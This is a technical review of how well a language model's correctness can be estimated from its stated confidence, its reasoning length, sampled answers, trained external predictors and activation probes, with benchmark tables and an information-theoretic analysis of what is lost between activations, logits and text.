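Accuracy on HotpotQA was nearly the same under both rewards, at 62% and 63%. With the ordinary reward, the calibration error fell only because the model was right more often, and its stated confidence did not help rank its answers by how likely they were to be right. On six datasets outside the training data, the ordinary reward raised the calibration error from 0.40 to 0.46, while the new reward cut it to 0.21. That error is still large, and on unfamiliar questions the model often gave contradictory answers confidences that added up to more than 1.

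Prompting could not replace the training. The new method also had the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a number. Asking the conventionally trained model for the same analysis lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward reached 0.09 without any analysis.

These results seem to conflict with those of Yoon and colleagues, whose reasoning models were also trained to give correct answers. The length and type of reasoning may explain the difference. The conventionally trained 7B model used an average of 92 tokens on HotpotQA, which left little room to explore alternatives. But other researchers have found that reasoning training can make overconfidence worse, so users cannot assume that a new reasoning model states its confidence accurately. Only the provider can apply this training to a commercial model, and users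 can check how well it worked only by testing the model on questions with known answers.

### The length of the reasoning

A model often reasons for longer on questions it finds difficult, so the length of its reasoning could measure its uncertainty without anyone asking how confident it is. In *U-Space* (2026), the median length for wrong answers was 1.33 to 4.79 times that for right answers on the four benchmarks. The lengths for right and wrong answers still overlapped heavily, so long reasoning is weak evidence that any single answer is wrong.

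Devic and colleagues reported in 2026 that length becomes a useful signal only after a model has been trained to reason. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) disputes this. On the mathematics set MATH-500, length alone had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.93 for eight models, averaging 0.87 for those trained to reason and 0.88 for the others. The best result came from Gemma 3 27B, which was not trained to reason. On this account, length is useful only for tasks where the amount of work varies a lot from question to question.

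The signal depends on the task. In the same study, its AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.22 for every model when the researchers moved to a different kind of question, the largest drop of any signal they measured. The relationship can even reverse, with longer reasoning accompanying better answers, so a user who treated long reasoning as a warning would be misled. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) had models extract causes and effects from documents, and most did slightly better when they reasoned for longer. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.50 on the quarter of cases with its shortest reasoning and 0.58 on the quarter with its longest.

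There appears to be no published test of length as a signal of uncertainty when the provider hides the reasoning and reports only a token count. In principle the count is enough, because the method uses only length and providers have to count hidden reasoning tokens to charge for them. Devic and colleagues found that length correlates strongly with the number of tokens at which the model was most uncertain how to continue, and that counting a few common words at which reasoning tends to branch works about as well as length. A user who sees only the token count cannot tell whether a trace is long because of such branching or because of a long but routine calculation. The count also depends on the effort setting and on how the provider trained the model to use fewer tokens, so a threshold learned on one version may fail on the next. Comparing the count with those for similar questions under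 the same settings would avoid some of these problems.

### Does the stated number draw on the internal signal?

Few studies compare a model's stated confidence with its activations. The closest comparison, by Damani and colleagues, favours the view that stated confidence is mostly imitation, at least in mathematics. After training with the ordinary reward, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, while a linear probe on its last layer reached 0.65. The activations therefore contained information about the model's errors that it did not express when asked. On HotpotQA the probe reached only 0.55, so the last layer contained little such information there. A probe on a middle layer or on the exact answer tokens might have found more.

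The tone of the text also affects a model's stated confidence. When Yoon and colleagues deleted phrases such as "maybe" from a model's written reasoning, its stated confidence rose, although the facts and arguments were almost unchanged. Wang and Zhang saw a similar effect with a method that prompts a model for an answer several times, with instructions ranging from very cautious to very confident. The most cautious instruction affected GPT-5-mini so strongly that its final confidence was much too low. On CoQA, its calibration error was 0.44, although 96% of its answers were right.

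However, tone does not seem to determine which answers the model rates most likely to be correct. When Yoon and colleagues removed the hedging phrases from a model's reasoning, the model gave almost every answer a confidence of either 95% or 65%, but its AUROC rose from 0.78 to 0.84. It had lost the cues for choosing a moderate number but could still distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. The edited reasoning still contained alternatives and second thoughts, so the model may have based its confidence on this text and not on anything hidden.

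Training provides more evidence that a model can learn to report what it knows. With the new reward, stated confidence in mathematics rose from 0.47 to 0.67, about level with the probe on the conventionally trained model, and on HotpotQA it rose well above the probe. But the reward also changed the model's activations, so the model may have built a new signal rather than learned to read one that was already there.

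Cao and colleagues trained probes on Qwen2.5-32B's hidden states to predict the model's own choice between its answers, without using labels for which answers were right. On familiar questions, the predictions matched correctness about as well as those of a probe trained on right and wrong labels, measured by the Brier score. On unfamiliar questions, they matched it substantially better. The hidden states therefore contain something close to what the model expresses when it chooses between options. This result concerns the probability of an option, which the model computes directly, whereas a written percentage also depends on the habits the model learned about how people use numbers.

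The evidence suggests that the level of a model's stated confidence depends heavily on wording and training, but that its ranking of answers by confidence draws partly on real information. How much of the model's internal signal is reflected in the ranking depends on the model and the form of the question. A stated "90%" is therefore best treated as a score to compare with other scores from the same model and prompt, and labelled examples can show how often answers with that score are correct.

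### Twenty-four text-only methods compared

Most of these methods come from papers that tested them on different models and questions. Wang and Zhang ran 24 text-only methods under the same conditions on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. They used three datasets with free-form answers (TriviaQA, HotpotQA and CoQA) and the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. Each test used 500 questions, plus another 50 for adjusting the methods. For methods that need repeated sampling, they drew five responses per question at a temperature of 1. GPT-5.1 graded the free-form answers.

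The table gives the range of average AUROCs within each family. Some methods work only with free-form answers or only with multiple choice.

| Family | Methods | Free-form answers | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one response | 4 | 0.70–0.77 | 0.75–0.80 |
| Stated confidence, averaged over five responses | the same 4 | 0.79–0.83 | 0.78–0.85 |
| Agreement between sampled answers | 11 | 0.76–0.78 | 0.69 |
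| Explanations and reasoning steps | 3 | 0.70–0.76 | 0.50–0.86 |
| Discussion between several copies or roles | 2 | 0.72–0.79 | 0.73–0.77 |
| Combinations of signals | 4 | 0.78–0.83 | 0.77–0.86 |

Stated confidence does better here than its reputation suggests. On free-form answers, a single response that assigns probabilities to several candidate answers scored 0.77, about the same as semantic entropy with five samples (0.76). Averaging the stated numbers over five responses raised the score to 0.83. This average uses both signals that a text-only user can collect, the stated confidence in each answer and the differences between runs. One method uses a fixed table to convert words such as "probably" into numbers, and these words were the least useful form of stated confidence for free-form answers.

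The eleven sampling methods performed very similarly. Those that use an entailment model to check whether answers agree generally beat those that measure how similar the answers sound, since two sentences can be nearly identical and still give different dates. SelfCheckGPT was the best of them on average, at 0.78.

SteerConf, the method that varies the instructions from cautious to confident, had the highest average on free-form answers, though by only 0.001. It multiplies the average stated confidence by two measures of stability, one for the confidence and one for the answer. DiNCo, another combined method, adds up the model's confidence in an answer and its rivals. If the total exceeds 1, it divides the confidence in the answer by that total. For example, if a model gives both Canberra and Sydney 0.9, each ends up with 0.5. DiNCo then averages this figure with the agreement between samples.

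For multiple-choice questions, the best methods use the answer options. One method, which has the model argue for every option before assigning probabilities, scored 0.86. Another did equally well by measuring how firmly the model keeps to an option when researchers replace it with "all other options are wrong". Comparing the steps of different chains of reasoning scored 0.50, no better than guessing, probably because two sound arguments for the same conclusion can have few steps in common. Discussion between copies of a model sometimes made results worse, because a wrong majority could persuade a correct minority to abandon its answer.

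No method was best for every dataset and model. SteerConf ranked answers best on HotpotQA, DiNCo on CoQA, and averaging the probabilities over candidates on TriviaQA. SteerConf also ranked answers best for the two Qwen models, but not for DeepSeek-V3.2 or GPT-5-mini. Averaging had the lowest calibration error overall, at 0.09 for free-form answers and 0.06 for multiple choice, but for GPT-5-mini on free-form answers, no method was better calibrated than asking once for a single number. On CoQA, averaging made that model's calibration worse because a few stray responses lowered its confidence in answers that were almost always right.

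Some of these differences are probably due to chance. GPT-5-mini got only about 25 of the 500 CoQA questions wrong, and with so few errors, an AUROC near 0.8 has a standard error of roughly 0.04 or 0.05. Gaps of 0.01 or 0.02 between leading methods in a single test mean little. There is stronger evidence that averaging stated confidence works better than asking once, since the advantage appeared in the averages for all four versions of the method, on both types of question.

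## The case that a separate model can judge the text

Sampling and stated confidence both take their evidence from the model that wrote the answer. Some researchers argue that this is unnecessary when the aim is to know whether the answer is right. If two models answer "Canberra" to the same question, both are right, whatever each one computed on the way. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs*, define the task as learning a function g of the question x and the answer y:

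g(x, y) ≈ E[s(y, y_true) | x, y]

Here s is the answer's score against the true answer, from 0 to 1. The formula has no term for the model that wrote y, so a different model could estimate g, and a user could run that model with full access.

The facts a second model has stored limit how good its estimate can be. It can check "Canberra" on its own if it has stored the capital of Australia, but it can't check the name of a small-town railway station's architect if it has stored nothing about the station. The best remaining evidence may then be whether the writing model had stored the name. Lack of access to the writing model's activations matters most in such cases.

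### A predictor trained on other models' mistakes

The most direct design is to train a model on graded answers, as Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) did in *Pinocchio*.

1. Collect answers from seven models to questions from 20 benchmarks, and grade them. Eleven of the benchmarks include images. The training set has 32,419 answers from Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6, Kimi 3 and three weaker models.
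2. Give an open model with 8 billion parameters the name of the benchmark, the name of the answering model, the question and the answer. Then ask whether the answer is correct, with the options "(i) No" and "(ii) Yes".
3. Adjust the open model with LoRA until it favours the right option.
4. For a new answer, apply softmax to the logits of the two options. The result for "Yes" is the probability that the answer is correct.

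The predictor scores an answer in one pass, which takes about a tenth of a second and requires no further calls to the commercial model. The team preferred benchmarks on which strong models get 20% to 80% right, because a predictor cannot learn to recognise errors from a benchmark that has almost none. They also kept all answers to the same question in one set, either training or test.

Pinocchio's AUROC was 0.862 on new answers from the seven models. The table compares Pinocchio with other methods on 1,953 test answers. Jev is a commercial service that returns probabilities for questions with fixed options, and the team could test it only on questions without images.

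| Method | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.610 | 0.299 |
| Stated confidence, corrected with labelled answers | 0.644 | 0.009 |
| Stated confidence combined with answer length | 0.649 | 0.021 |
| GPT-5-mini, asked to judge the answer | 0.532 | 0.110 |
| Jev | 0.666 | 0.133 |
| Pinocchio | 0.863 | 0.107 |

The correction almost eliminates the calibration error of stated confidence but barely improves its ranking, so Pinocchio's advantage is in ranking. The team did not compare Pinocchio with the strongest available methods. They asked for a single confidence number once, although Wang and Zhang found that averaging over several responses works better. GPT-5-mini is also weaker than many of the models whose answers it judged, so its poor score does not show that a stronger judge would fail.

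Sampling did badly on the same kind of question. The team drew ten answers from Llama 3.1 8B to each of 700 hard questions, and semantic entropy scored 0.476, slightly worse than guessing. The average log-probability of the tokens scored 0.413, while Pinocchio scored 0.811. The same sampling procedure reached 0.740 on the easier questions of TriviaQA, so its low score on the hard questions seems to be due more to the difficulty and length of the answers than to any fault in the procedure. At least one sampling method beat Pinocchio on three of the seven benchmarks, but Llama got only two to six answers out of 100 right on each of those three, so those comparisons are very imprecise.

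The researchers also tested Pinocchio on thirteen models that were not in its training data. The AUROCs ranged from 0.783 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.863 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and averaged 0.814. For GPT-6 Astra, which came out after Pinocchio was trained and gives its users only text, the AUROC was 0.804 on 380 answers.

### Difficulty or correctness?

A common objection is that such a predictor measures how hard a question is for models in general. The benchmark name alone is a strong hint about whether an answer is right, since the share of right answers in the test set ranged from 17% on one benchmark to 88% on another. The predictor's AUROC falls as such hints are removed.

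| Test of Pinocchio | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All answers together | 0.863 |
| All answers together, without the benchmark and model names | 0.813 |
| Each benchmark separately, averaged | 0.793 |
| Answers to the same question, averaged | 0.726 |

The last row uses 397 questions that some models got right and others got wrong. A predictor that saw only the question would give every answer to it the same score, and so would get an AUROC of 0.5. Pinocchio therefore judges the answers, though part of the headline figure comes from separating hard questions from easy ones. The model's name does not explain the result. When Hayes and colleagues labelled each answer with another model's name, the scores still tracked whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC of 0.705.

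It is less clear which features of the answer the predictor uses. It still reached an AUROC of 0.805 when the question was left blank. Without the question, it could not check whether the answer fit, so much of the signal must come from how the answer is written and from the benchmark and model names. Adding or deleting obvious hedges such as "maybe" and "I think" changed the AUROC by less than 0.02, so they do not explain the result. If the predictor relies on subtler features of style that accompany errors, it could fail on a model that writes its wrong answers in the same style as its right ones.

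The results also varied by subject. Pinocchio reached 0.958 on LiveBench, a regularly updated set of reasoning and coding problems, but only 0.653 on graduate-level science questions and 0.557 on a small set of expert questions with images. On three professional and scientific benchmarks, it rated 17% to 22% of the wrong answers more than 80% likely to be right. To reach 95% accuracy, human reviewers would still have to check 79% of the answers in the test, starting with the most doubtful, partly because nearly half the answers were wrong.

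### Imitating the closed model

A predictor like Pinocchio needs graded answers. Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) avoid this requirement in *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*. Their method, DisAAD, trains a small open model to imitate the closed one and then measures the small model's uncertainty.

1. Send 100 prompts to the closed model repeatedly. Half come from the subject of the test and half from general conversations. For each prompt, keep the ten answers that agree most closely in meaning.
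2. Train the small model, called a proxy, to predict these answers token by token. At the same time, train a second network to tell the proxy's answers from the closed model's, and penalise the proxy when the network succeeds. Stop when the network can no longer tell them apart.
3. Run the closed model's answer to a new question through the proxy, which computes logits for every token in the answer.
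4. Turn the logits into an uncertainty score for each token, and average the scores of the least certain tokens.

The last step treats the K largest logits as amounts of evidence, αₖ, with negative values set to zero. One part of the score measures how evenly the evidence is spread over the candidates. The other measures how little evidence there is in total:

EU = K / Σ(αₖ + 1)

Suppose two candidate tokens have logits of 20 and 18 at one position, and 4 and 2 at another. Softmax gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 at both positions, but EU is 0.05 at the first and 0.25 at the second. The idea is that low logits indicate a gap in the model's knowledge that the probabilities don't show. However, adding a constant to every logit leaves the model's predictions unchanged, so ordinary training doesn't directly make the overall level of the logits track knowledge. Whether the level tracks knowledge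 anyway is an empirical question.

DisAAD used a proxy model with only 3 billion parameters. On answers from GPT-4, it had AUROCs of 0.81 on TruthfulQA, 0.70 on biomedical questions and 0.69 on TriviaQA. The best sampling methods reached 0.66, 0.66 and 0.58.

Imitation explains little of this success. The researchers also ran the same small model without any imitation training, with these AUROCs on TruthfulQA:

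| Model that wrote the answers | Proxy before training | Proxy after training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.778 | 0.808 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.780 | 0.802 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.723 | 0.748 |

A small model not trained on GPT-4's answers did much better than sampling GPT-4, so most of the signal comes from the small model's own uncertainty about the text. Training on those answers added 0.02 to 0.03, but that gain may not reflect GPT-4's uncertainty at all, because half the training prompts came from the subject of the test. The first step also discards the less common answers, which would show where GPT-4 is uncertain.

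### Reading the text through an open model's activations

A probe can also use an open model's activations in place of the closed model's. Liu and colleagues feed a question and the closed model's answer into an open "tool" model, then train the probe on the tool model's activations and some scores based on its token probabilities.

They tested it on three open-weight models so they could compare the tool model's activations with the writing model's own. Gemma 7B served as the tool for the two Llama models, and Llama 2 7B for Gemma. The table gives AUROCs on TriviaQA and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects.

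| Writing model and dataset | Its own token probabilities | Its own activations | Tool model's activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, TriviaQA | 0.866 | 0.882 | 0.879 |
| Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA | 0.811 | 0.897 | 0.925 |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 0.861 | 0.874 | 0.843 |
| Gemma 7B, MMLU | 0.776 | 0.833 | 0.765 |
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | 0.698 | 0.719 | 0.732 |
| Llama 3 8B, MMLU | 0.793 | 0.830 | 0.766 |

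The study also covered translation and questions about a passage, for a total of twelve comparisons. Using the writing model's own activations worked better in seven. The tool model did better in all four comparisons for Llama 2 7B, probably because Gemma had more knowledge than Llama 2, but it did worse in all four for Llama 3 8B. Its largest shortfalls, of 0.06 to 0.07, were on MMLU, where the answer is a single letter and there is no wording to examine.

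Obeso and colleagues found that a probe built on one model works nearly as well on long answers written by another. In *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, Singh and Paudel (2026) tested seven models as readers, with a classifier trained on 72,135 samples. The best and worst differed by only 2.3 percentage points of AUROC, although the largest model was eighteen times the size of the smallest.

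A small model may be enough to judge an answer when the evidence is in the text. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) studied systems that answer from documents supplied with the question, and tested only whether the documents support the answer. They gave the documents, question and answer to an open model, averaged its activations over the answer's tokens at one middle layer, and fed that average to a logistic regression. With 15,090 labelled answers for training, four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894 on text from six writing models. Leaving a writing model out of the training data lowered the AUROC by about 0.02.

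The same study shows that how a judgment is extracted from the judging model matters more than the model's size. When the researchers asked the four models directly whether any part of the answer lacked support, the AUROCs were only 0.418 to 0.728. Pinocchio's developers saw a similar but smaller effect in an internal test, where a classifier on the predictor's hidden states scored 0.878 and the probability the predictor gave to "Yes" scored 0.859. Reading an open model's activations can therefore be worthwhile even when the closed model's are hidden. These results concern whether a document supports an answer. They do not carry over to questions answered from memory, which the judging model can't assess unless it has the facts itself.

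### Does a model have a privileged view of its own answers?

If a model had special access to its own correctness, it should predict its own errors better than another model can. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (*Generalized Correctness Models*, 2025) tested this with Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on roughly 10,000 of its own graded MMLU responses, and another copy on responses from the other model. In one version, the predictor saw only the question and predicted whether the model would get it right. In the other, it also saw the response. The table gives the AUROCs.

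| Model that answers | Model that predicts | Question only | Question and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.753 | 0.875 |

Qwen predicted Llama's errors better than Llama did, especially when it was given the response. Qwen is also better at MMLU, so it is more likely to get the right answer itself. Averaging over both models removes this difference in ability, and self-prediction is then ahead by about 0.01 with the question alone and behind by about 0.02 with the response. In another test, without any fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B was the best judge of itself and of the other four models.

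Xiao and colleagues then trained a single copy of Qwen3-8B on the graded responses of eight models. On MMLU, its AUROC was on average 0.041 higher than that of predictors each trained on one model's responses. It predicted the errors of the original Qwen3-8B better than a copy trained only on that model's responses (0.867 against 0.835). For Llama 3 70B, a much larger model, its AUROC was 0.849, compared with 0.584 for Llama's own P(True). A predictor can therefore be useful without having more knowledge than the model it judges, provided it has been trained on enough graded answers.

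Ashuach and colleagues argue that tests like these can hide privileged knowledge. In their experiments, pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so an outside probe can often predict whether the other model is right by detecting whether its own model knows the answer. They therefore trained the probes on all questions but measured the 5% advantage described earlier only on questions where only one of the two models was right. On those questions, the other model is wrong whenever the outside probe's own model knows the answer, so a signal that normally helps the probe now leads to wrong predictions. This may account for part of the 5%, and the rest is a small amount of privileged knowledge about stored facts.

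A model's own activations can also mislead. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) separated whether an answer is correct from whether the model judges it correct. The two usually agree, so a probe trained on correctness may be detecting the model's judgement instead. Where they strongly disagreed, probes often ranked wrong answers that the model judged correct above right answers that it judged wrong. The part of the signal that carried over between mathematics and factual recall also followed the model's judgement. A second model that does not make the same mistake might catch it, by judging the answer or by giving a different one when sampled.

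### When labelled errors are necessary

Trained predictors need examples of wrong answers as well as right ones. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about when a detector can work without examples of wrong answers. It considers a list of possible worlds, each defined by the set of statements that are true in it. K is the set for the actual world, and G is the set of statements that the language model can produce. The model hallucinates if G contains anything outside K.

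The detector receives the true statements one at a time. For any world on the list, it can also check whether a statement is true in that world, and it can check whether the model can produce the statement. After receiving each true statement, it guesses whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds if its guesses are all correct from some point on, however late.

The theorem says that a detector given only true statements can succeed exactly when it could also identify the actual world from those statements. Dana Angluin characterised in 1980 when that is possible, and few collections of worlds qualify. For example, suppose the statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and either all of them are true or only the first n are, for some unknown n. The model can produce all of them. If the detector receives only statements 1 to 5 for a long time, it must eventually conclude that the model hallucinates,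 since only those five may be true. If statements 6, 7, 8 and so on then appear, it must eventually reverse that conclusion, since all the statements may be true. An adversary who alternates between long stretches without new statements and runs of new ones can keep the detector switching forever.

The paper's example of an impossible case is solvable. In the example, the true statements are the multiples of an unknown number, and the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far eventually equals that number. This slip does not affect the theorem.

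Labelled errors remove the obstacle because a detector that eventually sees every possible statement marked true or false can wait for a false one that the model can produce. This works for any list of worlds.

The theorem is weaker support for trained predictors than it may seem. It concerns whether a model ever hallucinates, not which of its answers are wrong, and it sets no limit on how long the detector takes. The successful detector also needs a label for the very statement that the model gets wrong, whereas a useful predictor must judge unlabelled statements. The theorem also does not rule out semantic entropy or DisAAD, which use no labels. Those methods rely on a link between a model's behaviour and the truth, for example that invented answers vary, which the theorem does not assume.

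The number of labels needed is moderate. Pinocchio reached 91% of its full AUROC with 2,000 graded answers and 96% with 5,000. Correctness probes on a model's own activations also need labelled errors, so the need for labels is not a reason to prefer them. A harder requirement to meet is that someone must be able to grade the answers, which rules out many open-ended tasks.

### What happens when the models change

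A predictor learns from the errors of particular models, and later models may make different errors. When Hayes and colleagues trained only on the four strongest models, the average AUROC on eleven unseen models was 0.649. Adding GPT-5-mini raised it to 0.778, and adding the other two weaker models raised it to 0.814. Some of the gain may come from the larger training set, but the result suggests that errors differ considerably between strong and weak models. The score of 0.804 on GPT-6 Astra is more encouraging for users of new models, though it covers only one newer model.

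Calibration worsens more than ranking on new models and datasets. On four unseen open models, Pinocchio's calibration error averaged 0.26, and a correction fitted to 100 labelled answers from each model cut it to 0.06. When Xiao and colleagues applied a predictor trained on MMLU to TriviaQA, its AUROC matched that of a predictor trained on TriviaQA, but its calibration error was 0.105 instead of 0.023 until they corrected it with 5% of the TriviaQA data.

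When a model makes fewer errors, each warning also becomes less reliable. Suppose a predictor flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. If 35% of answers are wrong, about two-thirds of the flagged answers are real errors. If a better model gets 10% wrong, that share falls to less than a third. Rathmayr and colleagues saw this effect in their probes' F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that are correct. The score was 0.74 to 0.76 overall but only about 0.40 for the two writing models with error rates near 10%.

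Better models also make it harder to collect new errors for training a predictor. Strong models now make few mistakes on many text benchmarks, so Hayes and colleagues had to use questions with images. The very hard questions that still produce errors are among those their predictor handles worst. The tested models answered 17% of the expert questions in Humanity's Last Exam correctly, and the predictor gave more than half of those correct answers a probability below 0.2 of being right.

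## What is lost between activations, token probabilities and text

Advocates of probes disagree with advocates of text-only methods about how much information a model's text leaves out. Information about whether an answer is correct can be lost when the model turns its activations into token probabilities, and again when it turns those probabilities into words. A theorem from information theory shows that these steps cannot add such information, but only experiments can show how much they lose.

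### Information can only shrink along the way

Suppose a model must answer a question with YES or NO. Let h be its activation vector at the last layer and last position. The logit of each word is the dot product of h with that word's row in the output matrix, so the difference between the two logits, called the margin, is a single number:

m = logit(YES) − logit(NO) = u · h

Here u is the difference between the two rows. At a temperature of zero, the model answers YES whenever m is positive. At a temperature of 1, if it must choose between the two words, it answers YES with probability σ(m). Either way, the answer depends on h only through m. The data-processing inequality then applies. If C is the correct answer,

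I(C; h) ≥ I(C; m) ≥ I(C; answer)

where I is mutual information. Each step can lose information about the correct answer, and no step can add any. For example, suppose the margins are 5 and 4 on two questions whose correct answer is YES, and 3 and 2 on two whose correct answer is NO. The margin separates the two pairs perfectly. The model answers YES four times, so the answers don't separate them at all.

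Computing the logits normally preserves all the information in the model's final activation vector. Llama 3.1 8B produces 128,256 logits from a vector of 4,096 numbers, so anyone with all the logits and the output matrix could solve for the vector. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) used this relationship between logits and vector to estimate that the vectors in OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo had about 4,096 numbers. Information is lost when an API returns only a few logits or none.

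### What a text-only user cannot compute

The inequality also applies to the step from tokens to activations. The weights are fixed, so the tokens of the question and answer determine every activation. The activations therefore cannot hold more information about correctness than the question and answer together.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for almost any setting of the weights, two different prompts never produce the same last-token vector, so the vector retains all the information in the prompt. Billions of comparisons on six models found no two prompts with the same vector, and the paper's algorithm recovered exact prompts from the activations at a single layer.

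In principle, then, a user who reads "What is the capital of Australia?" and "Sydney" has everything needed to determine that the answer is wrong. But the user lacks the model's weights, which the model uses to store and apply facts. Mutual information does not account for this, because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme case in which replacing every sentence with a unique arbitrary number preserves all the mutual information, although the numbers are much less useful than a language model's vectors.

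Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that depends on what the observer can compute. An encrypted message has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the decrypted one, but only the decrypted one is useful to a reader without the key. Let F be the set of predictors that an observer can use. The observer's remaining uncertainty about Y after seeing X is the lowest average loss that any predictor in F can reach, and usable information is the reduction in that loss:

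H_F(Y | X) = min over f in F of E[−ln f(Y | X)]

I_F(X → Y) = H_F(Y) − H_F(Y | X)

If F contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. If F is smaller, computation can increase usable information, so the data-processing inequality no longer holds.

For example, suppose an early layer of a model represents whether the words in a statement belong together (a) and whether the statement contains "not" (b).

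| Statement | a | b | a × b | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital of Australia | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Canberra is not the capital of Australia | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sydney is not the capital of Australia | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Together, a and b determine whether each statement is true. But no weighted sum of them separates the true statements from the false ones, so a linear probe has no usable information. If a later layer computes a × b, the probe can use the formula a + b − 2ab, which is always right, and the usable information rises to ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The later layer adds no information in Shannon's sense, but it computes a product that the linear probe cannot compute itself.

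Under this definition, the loss from hiding activations depends on the user's other tools. A text-only user who can run a second model has a larger F than one who can only read, but the second model doesn't help with facts that only the original model has stored.

### A model that always answers YES

Villuri and colleagues measured what is lost at each step on a task with one-word answers. They used 30 patterns of logical argument, each written out on 20 topics, giving 600 sets of premises. Each set came with its true conclusion and a false one that differed by a single edit, such as an added "not" or two swapped names. The model read the premises and one conclusion, and had to say whether the conclusion followed.

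Qwen3-0.6B, an open-weight model with 0.6 billion parameters, answered YES to all 1,200 questions. Half of its answers were right, but an observer who saw only the text could not tell which ones. The table shows how well an observer at each level could rank valid conclusions above invalid ones.

| What the observer sees | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model's answer | 0.500 |
| The margin between YES and NO | 0.887 |
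| Layer 18, through a linear probe | 0.964 |

The team always tested the probe on a pattern of argument absent from its training data. More than four-fifths of the drop from 0.964 to 0.500 comes at the last step, where the model turns the margin into a word. A user would have had most of the information with log-probabilities, but none of it with only one answer per question.

Some of the signal was also in the text of the questions. Counting the words that the premises and the conclusion shared gave an AUROC of 0.759. A probe on activations from the conclusion alone reached 0.817, partly because false conclusions often sound implausible. When the false conclusion kept the same words but swapped the roles of two things, the conclusion-only probe fell to 0.592 while the probe on the full question reached 0.915, so the model had done at least some of the logic.

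A probe on Phi-3.5-mini, a different open-weight model about six times the size of Qwen3-0.6B, reached 0.990 on the same questions. For this task, a user who saw only Qwen's text could have checked its answers more accurately with Phi than with Qwen's own activations.

### One misplaced threshold

The small model's answers were uninformative because it answered YES every time. Its margins were usually larger for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, but all of them were above zero, the point at which the answer changes to NO. Their mean was 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

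Villuri and colleagues corrected this by changing only the threshold. They chose it using 29 of the 30 patterns of argument, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every pattern. Raising the threshold from zero to about 2.93 increased the share of correct answers from 50.0% to 81.0%. Answering YES to the half of the questions with the largest margins did equally well and needed no labelled answers, but it relied on knowing that half the conclusions were valid.

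If an API accepts a logit bias, a user can make this correction without seeing the logits by adding −2.93 to the logit of YES. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) uses a similar method to adapt a model to a task, adding the same set of biases at every step. A user without log-probabilities would still have to find the right value, for example by trying several on questions with known answers. The value also depends on the prompt. When Villuri and colleagues applied a threshold from one phrasing to another, accuracy was 77% to 83% if the two phrasings had similar offsets, but 63% to 75% if the offsets differed by two standard deviations.

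The offset explained most of the effect of wording on accuracy. The experiments covered five models, with three phrasings, four pairs of answer words and two orders of the options. Across the 90 combinations whose answer words had a natural meaning, accuracy fell steadily as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Once the offset exceeded about two standard deviations, the answers were no better than guessing. The ranking by margin changed much less. A text-only user could therefore see a model fail with one prompt and succeed with another, even though its margins separated valid from invalid conclusions about equally well with both prompts.

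Adding four worked examples to the prompt, which any text-only user can do, had much the same effect as moving the threshold. The mean margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and 81.4% of the answers were right. The AUROC of the margin barely changed, rising from 0.880 to 0.893 on the questions used in this comparison. The examples changed the order of the margins somewhat, with a rank correlation of 0.79 between old and new, but most of their benefit came from shifting the margins toward zero.

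Letting the model reason for up to 2,048 tokens raised accuracy further, to 90.2%. No threshold on the original margins could match that, and a probe on the activations from the original prompt classified 89.8% of the questions correctly. The data-processing inequality still holds, because it covers a single pass from h to an answer. A model that reasons attends to the question again with every token it writes, so its final answer depends on much more computation than the first margin did. Reasoning can therefore add some of the information that a single-word answer omits to the text.

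### Larger models lose less

Villuri and colleagues repeated the test on larger models from the same family.

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, free text | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Correct answers, forced choice of YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Correct answers, corrected threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
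| Probe minus margin, before rounding | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

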